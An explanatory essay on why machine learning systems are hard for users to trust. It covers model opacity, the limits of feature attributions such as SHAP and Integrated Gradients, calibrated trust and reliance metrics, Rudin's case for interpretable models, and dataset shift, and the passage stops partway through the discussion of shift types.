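# Why machine learning systems are hard to make trustworthy for their users: opacity, misplaced trust and weak human control

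## What makes a learned system trustworthy to the person using it

A learned system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. Its developers choose a general mathematical form, collect cases with the right answers, and run a procedure that adjusts the form until its outputs match those answers. Nobody writes the rule that turns an input into an output. Hospitals use learned systems to sort medical scans, and chatbots are learned systems too.

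A system deserves its user's trust if it performs well on that user's cases, the user can find out where it performs badly, and a person can correct its mistakes. Learned systems have trouble meeting each of these conditions. Their workings are hard to explain. People may trust them more than their performance justifies, partly because some systems seem human. They are also hard to control, since their behaviour comes from a fixed body of data that the user did not choose and usually cannot change.

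### How a network gets its rules

Most learned systems today are neural networks. A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to each sum, often one that turns negative results into zero. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs can have a million weights. Image classifiers commonly have millions of weights, and large chatbots have billions.

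Training sets the weights. Each training example pairs an input with a label, the answer that the model learns to reproduce. The weights start at random values, so the first outputs are worthless. A formula called the loss measures how far each output lies from its label. For a yes-or-no classifier the usual loss is −log(p), where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label: a p of 0.99 costs about 0.01, and a p of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Calculus then gives the slope of the average loss for each weight, and the procedure moves every weight a little way downhill:

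new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

After many thousands of such steps, the outputs mostly agree with the labels. The network follows some rule, but the rule exists only as arithmetic spread across all the weights. An engineer can print out every weight and still not know why the network labeled a particular X-ray as pneumonia.

The loss measures only how well the model's outputs match the labels on the training cases. A wrong label changes the weights just as a right one does, and a shortcut that works on the training cases lowers the loss just as well as medical knowledge would. The training distribution is the population of cases the examples came from. When the cases in use differ from it, because of a new scanner or younger patients, the difference is called a distribution shift, and a good record on the old cases becomes weaker evidence about performance on the new ones.

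Chatbots are trained with the same arithmetic but different labels. In the first stage, the input is a stretch of text and the label is the next word or word fragment, so the labels come from the text itself. Then people rate or compare the model's replies, and developers use the ratings to shift the weights toward replies that people prefer. Often they do this by training another network to predict the ratings. Many developers also train the model on tasks that software can grade, such as mathematics and programming. Replies that raters like are often correct, but the ratings don't guarantee it.

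### An X-ray classifier and a chatbot

A hospital might use a network to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays. For each X-ray, the network outputs a probability, such as 0.93, but no reason. Software can add a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a share of the credit for one output and is usually drawn as a coloured patch over the image. A radiologist who sees a patch on the lower left lung knows where to look, but not what about that region mattered.

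Suppose also that most of the pneumonia films in the training data came from a portable scanner, because the sickest patients could not leave their beds. A network could then reach a low loss by detecting traces of the portable scanner. Its accuracy would look excellent at the hospital that supplied the data, so the staff would trust it, but it would fail at a clinic that uses one scanner for everybody. A radiologist who catches a mistake can overrule the network for that patient, but this doesn't change the weights, so the network will make the same mistake on the next similar film until somebody gathers corrected examples and retrains it.

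When a person asks a chatbot whether to leave a job or stop taking a medicine, the chatbot gives reasons with its answer. Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning produced before or with the answer. This reasoning doesn't solve the opacity problem, because it is more output from the same weights, and only testing can show whether it matches the computation that produced the answer.

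The chatbot also writes in the first person, apologises and offers sympathy. Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits such as feelings or understanding to a machine, may lead users to trust a chatbot in a way that a bare score of 0.93 would not. Users can also correct the chatbot in plain words, which seems to make it easier to steer too, but a correction only adds to the text the model processes in that conversation and doesn't change the weights. Unless the product stores the correction, the next conversation starts without it.

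Human control is a person's ability to notice a wrong output, change or stop it, and have the correction last. Both users have some of this control, but their corrections don't last. A hospital can regain some control through deferral, in which the model passes some cases to a person instead of answering. For example, it could pass on every film with a score between 0.3 and 0.7. This helps only if the model's mistakes tend to fall in that range. A film scored 0.93 because of the scanner would not be sent to a person.

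### The same troubles in older machines

People trusted machines too much long before neural networks, including in one famous case where anyone could read the machine's rules. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that held typed conversations by rearranging the user's own words. The program found the highest-ranked keyword in a sentence, split the sentence using a template attached to that keyword, and put the pieces into a stock reply. For example, it turned "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you" by finding "you" and "me" and keeping the word between them.

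ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can ask a patient to talk about boats without seeming ignorant of boats. Users credited the program with background knowledge and insight, which Weizenbaum, who wrote it, called the speaker's own contribution to the conversation. Some were very hard to convince that the program was not human. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret such exchanges, and did not set out to make a chatbot.

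Weizenbaum thought that when a program's workings are explained in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". That kind of explanation requires a script that people can read, which ELIZA had but a neural network lacks.

Human control of automation also has a history, mostly in factories and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job. The computer considers more factors, and does so faster, so nobody can verify its decisions as they happen. The operator can only decide whether they look acceptable, relying on judgement the company had already found inadequate. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Even a motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about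 half an hour, and supervisors lose skills that they no longer practise.

Two of Bainbridge's recommendations are hard to apply to learned systems. One was that automatic systems should fail obviously, but a confidence score of 0.93 looks the same whether the prediction is right or wrong. The other was that a computer whose decisions need detailed checking should use methods, and work at a pace, that the operator can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Bainbridge had in mind machines whose decisions somebody could in principle specify. A neural network has no such specification, so even someone who patiently checks its decisions afterwards has no rules to check them against.

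In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways that people's work with automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to stop monitoring it or to make bad decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the effect on the people who still work in it.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often come from ignoring how rare the condition is. If 10 of 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia, a classifier that flags 90% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones raises 9 true alarms and 99 false ones. A radiologist who finds that eleven of every twelve alarms are false may well stop looking at them, including the 9 that are true.

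### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

To explain why people misuse and disuse machines, Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance in *Trust in automation* (2004). They defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person then does with the machine or its advice. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and people often trust systems that lack it, as Visser, Peters and colleagues stress in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023).

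Lee and See borrowed a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Other researchers define trust as a willingness to depend on something when a mistake would seriously harm the person depending on it, which is closer to the intention. For most purposes trust can mean that willingness, as long as it is kept separate from the act of depending. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that the advice is the best on offer.

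A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how far they relied on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Lee and See describe two cases of over-reliance. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when a faulty navigation system took the ship off course and aground. In a case of under-reliance, some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

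Less trust would have helped the pilots but made matters worse in the mills. Both groups needed calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how well the system performs on the case at hand. If the X-ray classifier is correct on 95% of adult films and 70% of infants' films, a radiologist who treats every output as 90% reliable may be about right overall but still trust it far too much with infants. That radiologist's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which means that trust should match how well the system performs particular functions at particular moments, and not just its performance as a whole.

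People who are inclined to trust automation do not necessarily rely on it too much. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. One explanation they suggest is that trusting people adjust better to what a machine can do, though they say this needs more study.

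People base their trust in a machine on information about what it does, how it works and why its designers built it. Opacity removes most of the information about how it works. A radiologist can still rely on a system's record of performance. Someone who asks a chatbot about leaving a job usually has no such record, so they have to judge the chatbot by its apparent purpose, and they can easily take a friendly tone as evidence of that purpose.

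### Explanations and confidence scores

Developers hope to fill the gap with explanations. A good explanation of a bad output ought to lower trust in the system, though Visser and colleagues note that many researchers have assumed explanations raise it. An explanation is faithful if it matches what drives the model's output, and plausible if it convinces a person. It can have either quality without the other.

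In the portable scanner example, a faithful attribution would put a coloured patch over a mark at the edge of the film. The radiologist would find this absurd and rightly distrust the output. A patch over the lung would look sensible but be misleading. The danger is greater with written explanations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier work in which people given long textual explanations tended to believe the plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

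Confidence scores invite a similar confusion, because the word calibration has two uses. Confidence calibration belongs to the model. Of all the answers that it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right, and likewise at every other level:

P(answer is right | stated confidence is c) = c

A system's confidence scores can be calibrated when its user's trust is not, and the reverse is also possible. A classifier that is right on 80% of X-ray films and gives each one a confidence of 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a radiologist find the 20% it gets wrong. A radiologist may also ignore well-calibrated scores, or may learn from experience that the system does badly with infants and trust it less for them without seeing any scores. When a chatbot writes "I'm certain", the phrase is generated text, and somebody has to check such replies against the facts before it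 can be treated as a measure of how likely they are to be right.

### Two rates for judging reliance

To see whether people rely on advice when they should, experimenters need to know what they would have answered without it. Participants therefore answer first, see the advice, and answer again. Schemmer and colleagues built two measures on this procedure:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
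- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person's first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Both range from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. Suppose a trainee radiologist judges whether each of 100 films shows pneumonia, and never changes an answer that the classifier agrees with.

| First answer | Advice | Films | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
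| Right | Right | 58 | 58 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 78 |

Relative AI reliance is 11/22, or 50%, and relative self-reliance is 9/12, or 75%. The trainee alone would have got 70 films right and the classifier alone 80. Together they got 78, so the advice helped the trainee, but the pair still did worse than the classifier alone. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the pair does better than either member alone. A trainee who always went with whichever of the two was right would have got 92.

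The 66 films on which trainee and classifier agreed count toward neither rate, because agreement doesn't show whether the advice had any influence. Older measures include these films. By those measures, the trainee followed correct advice 69 times out of 80, or 86%, although the trainee had already reached the same answer in 58 of those cases. The trainee also "over-relied" on 11 of 20 wrong outputs, but gave up a right answer in only three of those cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found both approaches in use across 22 experiments. Ten reported relative AI reliance, and 13 reported over-reliance in the older style.

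Neither rate means much alone. Suppose a redesigned screen makes the advice more persuasive, so that the trainee now accepts 16 of the 22 good corrections but keeps only 6 of the 12 right answers. The final score rises from 78 to 80, although the trainee has become no better at telling good advice from bad. Accepting advice more often raises the score because the classifier is usually right.

In one group in the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 100 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a classifier but no explanations. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, participants switched about 30% of the time (relative AI reliance). When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept it about 72% of the time (relative self-reliance). The researchers took the second figure as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice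 to a high degree. But participants still switched to wrong advice about 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice, so both figures could equally reflect a general reluctance to change answers.

Both rates can also be calculated only when the correct answer is known. For an X-ray classifier it is, at least once the patient's later course is known, but much of what people ask chatbots has no known correct answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker whose software correctly names the shorter of two paths. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from a storm, slips and suffers a head injury. The advice was right and relying on it was "appropriate", but path length was the wrong thing to ask about. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the related point that personal and moral questions may have no single correct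 answer. For chatbots, the rates therefore suit questions about the maximum dose of a medicine far better than questions about leaving a job.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A mathematical proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has built yet. For example, it can show that no method of explanation will have a certain set of desirable properties. But a proof doesn't establish how often the troublesome cases occur in a hospital, and real networks may not fit its assumptions.

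A researcher can test a model by erasing the scanner mark from a film, leaving everything else unchanged and seeing whether the model's predicted probability falls. This gives direct evidence of what drives the output. The result holds for that model and for inputs like those in the test, but it may not hold for the next version. The test also doesn't show what a radiologist would have done with the output.

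To show that a change in the screen or the wording caused a change in behaviour, researchers need experiments that randomly assign people to different versions. But these experiments sacrifice realism. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers and seven simulated the AI. In the hotel-review experiment, the classifier was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that its advice was wrong half the time. Participants earned 12 cents for each correct decision. If trust means depending on something when a mistake would have serious consequences, an experiment with such low stakes may capture little of it.

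Records of deployed systems cover real professionals making decisions with real stakes. They seldom include a comparison group, and a log that shows a radiologist accepting an output usually does not show what the radiologist thought beforehand, so researchers cannot calculate either reliance rate from it. Surveys reach many people but collect only what they say about their attitudes and habits. A court file may document in detail how one person came to act on a chatbot's advice and what followed, but it cannot show how common this is, because people do not sue when the advice turns out well.

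## Mathematical limits on explaining a network's output

A hospital that buys an X-ray classifier gets a finished network, so any explanation of its outputs has to come from software that runs afterwards. Researchers call such explanations post-hoc, and feature attributions are a common kind. The software takes the network, one input and a baseline for comparison, and returns a number for each feature. The number is positive if the feature raised the output relative to the baseline and negative if it lowered it. For an X-ray, the software uses these numbers to colour the image.

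The baseline can be a single input, such as an all-black image, or a collection, such as the training data. If the classifier scores a film at 0.93 and the baseline at 0.10, the attributions usually add up to the difference, 0.83.

### Two ways to divide the credit

One popular method, SHAP, uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP as a framework that unites six earlier methods. Imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time and noting how far the output moves at each step. The size of a step depends on which features came before it, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average step over every possible order:

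φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the model's output given only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before feature i.

A network can't run with missing input values, so explanation software has to fill them in. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the network's expected output given the revealed features, S. Common software instead draws the missing values from the training data, ignoring the revealed ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. When they aren't, the software may give a newborn an adult's weight, so the explanation depends partly on the network's output for an impossible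 patient.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a different method, Integrated Gradients. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and adds up the slope of the output F along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average slope for feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature moves. The average matters because the slope at the input alone can mislead. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At a value of 2 the slope is zero, so the slope alone would give the feature no credit, even though it raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope between 0 and 2, which is 1/2, by the distance of 2 and gives the feature a credit of 1.

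With an all-black baseline, a black pixel gets no credit, however the network uses it, because its value is the same as the baseline's. This can be a problem for chest X-rays, where air looks black and a radiologist may care a great deal about air in the wrong place.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can disagree even about a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. For inputs of 1 and 3, with a baseline of 0 for both, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because that input alone determines the output along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

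### One explanation for two different models

Attribution methods are hard to test on data. If erasing the highlighted pixels changes the output, the pixels may have mattered, or the output may have changed only because the network was not trained on images with missing regions. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore turned to axioms, properties that any good method should have. Two of these axioms are central to what follows.

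Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

Linearity concerns models that are sums of separate parts, one for each feature. In such a model, a feature's attribution should be the same as if its own part were the whole model:

if f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), then φⱼ for f = φⱼ for fⱼ alone

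Sundararajan and colleagues use a broader version, which covers any weighted sum of two networks. SHAP satisfies both axioms, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild smoothness conditions. Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy completeness, give no credit to missing features, and never reduce a feature's credit when its contribution grows. Such a proof shows only which formula follows from the axioms, so the axioms may still not suit the question a doctor is asking.

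Two models each take the same two yes-or-no inputs, a shadow on the lung and a fever. Model A outputs 1 only if both are present. Model B outputs the average of the two inputs.

| Shadow, fever | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a patient with both inputs present and a baseline of (0, 0), the inputs can be added in two orders. In Model A, the first input added contributes nothing and the second contributes 1, so each input averages 1/2 across the two orders. In Model B, each input contributes 1/2 in either order, so its average is also 1/2. Integrated Gradients doesn't distinguish the models either. It needs a smooth function, but the product of the two inputs matches Model A on every row of the table, and Integrated Gradients gives each input of that product 1/2.

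A doctor who wants to know how much the alarm depends on the fever would get the same explanation from both models, even though removing the fever lowers Model A's output to 0 and Model B's only to 0.5. The attributions are correct by their own definition, but they don't answer the doctor's question. The doctor could answer it by running each model once more with the fever set to 0.

### The impossibility theorem

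In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for any difference in behaviour a user wants to detect, there are models that differ in that way but share an attribution. This is a stronger result than a single example of two models sharing an attribution, which might be unimportant because any summary of a complicated model will fit more than one model.

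They set the problem up as a hypothesis test. Suppose a risk score depends on a blood marker, and a doctor wants to know what would happen if one patient's marker went up a little. Under one hypothesis the score rises, and under the other it falls. The doctor sees only the attribution and then decides, perhaps with the help of a coin, whether to reject the first hypothesis. Two numbers measure how well this works:

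- Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, for whichever rising model gives the doctor the most trouble.
- Sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, for whichever falling model gives the doctor the most trouble.

A doctor who ignores the attribution and flips a coin scores 0.5 on each. One who always rejects scores 0 and 1. Every such way of guessing gives a total of exactly 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that with any complete and linear method,

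specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no rule for reading the attributions has a better guarantee than guessing.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the patient's marker be 1 and the baseline 0. In one model, the score equals the marker. In another, the score rises with a slope of 3 until the marker reaches 0.5, then falls with a slope of −1. Both models give 0 at the baseline and 1 for the patient, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both. If the marker rises to 1.1, the score becomes 1.1 in the first model and 0.9 in the second. The general proof similarly keeps the desired behaviour near the patient's value and adjusts the slope of a straight line outside that range until the average over the baseline gives the desired attribution. A doctor who sees the same attribution for both models must reject the claim that the score is rising with the same probability, h, in each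 case. The doctor is then right with probability h for the falling model and 1 − h for the rising one, and these add up to 1.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the patient's value and the baseline includes some values outside the small range in question. The second is that the class of possible models contains the functions used in the proof, which can have any behaviour of interest near the patient and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. Networks that turn negative sums into zero compute functions made of straight pieces, so even moderately large ones satisfy the second assumption.

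People do use attributions to answer these questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on survival, which such values don't establish. Similarly, a positive attribution for income doesn't mean that earning more would raise an applicant's chance of a loan.

The best reason to doubt that the theorem matters in a hospital is that its guarantee concerns the worst model in the class, and training may rarely produce such a model. In response, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for a family of very simple curves, a·xⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also tested networks trained on eight ordinary datasets, where SHAP and Integrated Gradients mostly did little better than guessing.

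### How a user can escape the theorem

Linear models escape because they are too simple to satisfy the richness assumption. In a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is the feature's weight times its distance from the average. If a 70-year-old patient gets 0.4 for age and the average age is 50, the weight is 0.4/20, or 0.02 a year, and the user knows how the model responds to age everywhere. (A patient of exactly average age would get 0 and reveal nothing.)

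This limit also does not apply to the plain slope of the output, because the slope is not a complete method. For small enough changes, the slope correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't guarantee. The more sharply the function bends, the smaller those changes must be.

Users can also skip attributions and query the model repeatedly. Suppose they know a limit L on how fast the output can change, and want to find out whether moving a feature by up to δ can shift the output by at least ε. Bilodeau and colleagues give a test that never raises a false alarm and, after n random queries, detects a real effect with probability

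1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, five queries give a detection rate of about 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For a watermark covering ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. A computer can handle that many, but a whole film has far more than ten pixels, so the user needs to suspect particular pixels beforehand. The theorem does not make networks impossible to understand, but it does mean that a user should decide on the question before choosing the method.

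Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, studied how simple a model has to be before explanations help. They considered all the models that fit what a user already knows, including the prediction for one case, and called an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases. They proved that for decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, SHAP is uninformative if the trees can be arbitrarily deep but informative if their depth is limited. Slopes are uninformative for smooth functions in general but informative if there is a limit on how fast the slope can change.

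An explanation counts as "informative" here if it rules out a single pattern, which is far from enough to make it useful. The negative results are more striking because common methods fail even this weak test when the model can be arbitrarily complex. Günther and colleagues attribute the failure to the task, not the algorithms. They suggest supplying extra facts with each explanation, such as how stable the model is around the case. They also accept that explanations with no guarantee may do little harm when a developer is exploring data or debugging code, but a patient or a court needs more than that.

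### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Another option is to build models that need no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that high-stakes decisions should be made with inherently interpretable models, which take a form people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a points score. The model itself is then the explanation, so the explanation is automatically faithful.

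Part of the argument is that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched a black box everywhere, it could replace the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, it misleads the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when. This argument works well against explanations that imitate the whole model with a simpler one, but less well against SHAP, which aims only to account for one output and does so exactly when the software computes the values exactly. With SHAP, the problem is what people infer from the numbers, as the two-input example shows.

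A model that imitates another model's predictions well can still give the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it. If so, an imitation that used race could still have copied the scores fairly well because of that correlation.

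Rudin's main evidence that interpretable models can be accurate also comes from this case. An algorithm called CORELS found a rule list that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The list is also less prone to typing errors because it needs fewer entries. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error.

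Rudin acknowledges that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, not because it is too complicated. Showing that courts can do without a secret formula therefore doesn't show that a hospital can do without a neural network. A 2018 credit-scoring competition provides more relevant evidence. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models performed just as well.

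To explain why this might happen often, Rudin points out that limited data usually allow many models to be nearly as good as the best one. These models are called the Rashomon set, and the larger the set, the better the chance that it contains a simple model. This is a conjecture about typical data, and even if a simple model exists, finding it may take a lot of computation.

The existence of many equally good models also limits feature attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them for a single model can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally good models can rely on different features from a correlated group. In 68% of 77 public datasets, the feature that SHAP ranked as most important differed between models. The paper does not present this as a fault in SHAP, which computes the right values for each model.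 But a doctor who is told that blood pressure was "the most important factor" may be learning what one of many possible models relied on, and little about the disease.

### Images and language

The usual reply to Rudin is that interpretable models are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee had written that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often hard for even experts to interpret. Rudin's examples answer this objection well for tables of meaningful features, such as age and prior offences. The objection is harder to answer for images and language, because a single pixel or word fragment means little alone, and a short list of rules about pixels would be neither accurate nor informative.

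Rudin grants that deep networks brought major gains on images, and offers prototype networks as a compromise. A prototype network compares parts of a picture with parts of training images, and bases its answer on a weighted sum of the similarities. It might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Rudin reports that such networks were approximately as accurate as the networks they were built from. The explanation is faithful because the network actually uses these comparisons to compute its answer. But it is incomplete, because the network also learns its measure of similarity, and a user can see that two patches count as alike without learning why.

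For language, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a similar case. Ordinary training rewards only prediction, so it does not tie the network's internal workings to units that a person could read. Explanations added later can succeed but are not guaranteed to. The paper proposes training the model from the start so that its outputs can be explained in terms of its inputs, concepts and training data. That would answer the objection that explanations may not be faithful to the model, but answering the objection about accuracy requires a comparison with the best ordinary models on the same tasks.

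The two sides are closer than the title of Rudin's paper suggests. Rudin puts forward two possible rules. The first would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions, but only where an interpretable model performs equally well. The second, weaker rule would make organisations report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Neither would ban a chatbot if no interpretable model performs as well. The weaker rule seems hard to object to, since without it a hospital can't know how much accuracy it gains by using an opaque model.

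### Does explainable AI rest on false assumptions?

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the whole project of explaining black boxes to users after the fact rests on paradoxes, confusions and five false assumptions about trust, transparency and how people come to understand things. They reject, for example, the belief that transparency produces trust. They exclude interpretable models from this criticism and accept that attribution tools help developers debug.

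Their central paradox is that no explanation of a deep network can be both faithful to it and simple enough for users to follow. This is persuasive for explanations of a whole network, but it fails for narrow questions, which can have short, true answers such as "without the scanner mark, the score falls from 0.93 to 0.20". Bilodeau and colleagues' repeated queries produce answers of this kind.

Afroogh and colleagues also argue that the field confuses how a model works with how the world works. A loan model may give weight to age even if age doesn't cause default. It may use age only to correct for noise in another feature. Defenders of attribution can accept this. Sarpong and Commey separate attribution from causal analysis, and argue that an attribution is meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind it. They propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report their baseline,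 their way of filling in missing features and similar choices. The checklist would help a specialist tell why two methods disagree. It would be much less useful to a radiologist who has thirty seconds to interpret a coloured patch, and it would not remove the limits set by the impossibility theorem.

The criticism about trust only partly applies to Lundberg and Lee, who claimed that correct interpretation brings "appropriate user trust", which is not the same as more trust. Testing whether explanations achieve that requires experiments with people.

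An exact SHAP value is a fixed property of a model and a baseline, and for a linear model it reveals the weights. For complex models, the theorem rules out a guarantee that such values show how the output would respond to a change. The mathematics doesn't support the stronger claim critics sometimes make, which *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) summarises as the view that any match between an explanation and the model's reasoning is "merely a matter of chance".

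Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to test and certify what systems do instead of relying on explanations, much as doctors relied on clinical trials of acetaminophen for decades without fully knowing how the drug works. This is sensible for a system whose outputs can be checked, and the theorem doesn't limit it. But a classifier's accuracy, unlike a drug's chemistry, may vary between hospitals. Rudin cites a network that had learned to use the word "portable" in X-ray images, and argues that an interpretable model, or even a post-hoc explanation, would have exposed the problem. Certification based on X-rays from the original hospital could have missed it.

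## Why fixed data and labels limit what users can control

A test on films from the original hospital shows how a classifier performs at that hospital. Expecting the same result at another hospital relies on an assumption behind nearly all machine learning, that future cases will come from the same source as the old ones.

### What training guarantees

Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991), described learning with three components: a source of inputs, a "supervisor" who returns an answer for each input, and a machine that can compute any of a set of functions. The inputs are independent draws from a fixed but unknown distribution, and the supervisor's way of answering is fixed too. The aim is to find the weights w with the lowest risk, which is the average loss over the whole population:

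R(w) = expected value of L(y, f(x, w))

Nobody has the whole population, so developers minimise the average loss over the n training examples instead:

E(w) = (1/n) × Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, w))

This substitution is called empirical risk minimisation. For yes-or-no classifiers, Vapnik gives a limit on how far it can mislead. With probability at least 1 − η, every function in the set satisfies

true error < training error + √( [h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln η] / n )

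Here h measures how flexible the set of functions is. It is the largest number of cases to which the functions can give every possible combination of answers. The set of rules that add up 1,000 weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off has an h of 1,001. At 95% probability, the extra term is then about 25 percentage points with 100,000 examples and about 3 points with 10 million.

For networks with millions of weights, h is usually so large that this bound gives no useful guarantee. Developers instead rely on a test set of labelled cases kept out of training. With 1,000 independent test films, the measured error has a 95% probability of being within about 4 percentage points of the true error, but only if developers use the test set once. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) warns that when developers keep going back to the test set, information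 from it leaks into training and the reported performance becomes unrealistic.

Both guarantees assume that every case, past and future, is drawn independently from the training distribution. Ten thousand films of 500 patients are not 10,000 independent draws, because films of the same patient resemble each other. Films from a new hospital violate the assumption more seriously, because they come from a different distribution. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantees cover only the average error. If 5% of patients are infants, a classifier can be wrong about every infant and still have an error rate of 5%.

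### Covariate, label and concept shift

A population of cases has a joint distribution P(x, y) of inputs and labels, which can be factored in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, sorted out a confused vocabulary by asking which factor changes. In the X-ray example:

- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. The hospital starts to see older patients, but a film with a given appearance is as likely as before to show pneumonia.
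- Label shift, which they call prior probability shift: P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. A screening clinic sees fewer sick people, but pneumonia looks the same in those who have it.
- Concept shift: the relation between x and y changes. The hospital adopts a stricter definition of pneumonia, so the same film now gets a different label.

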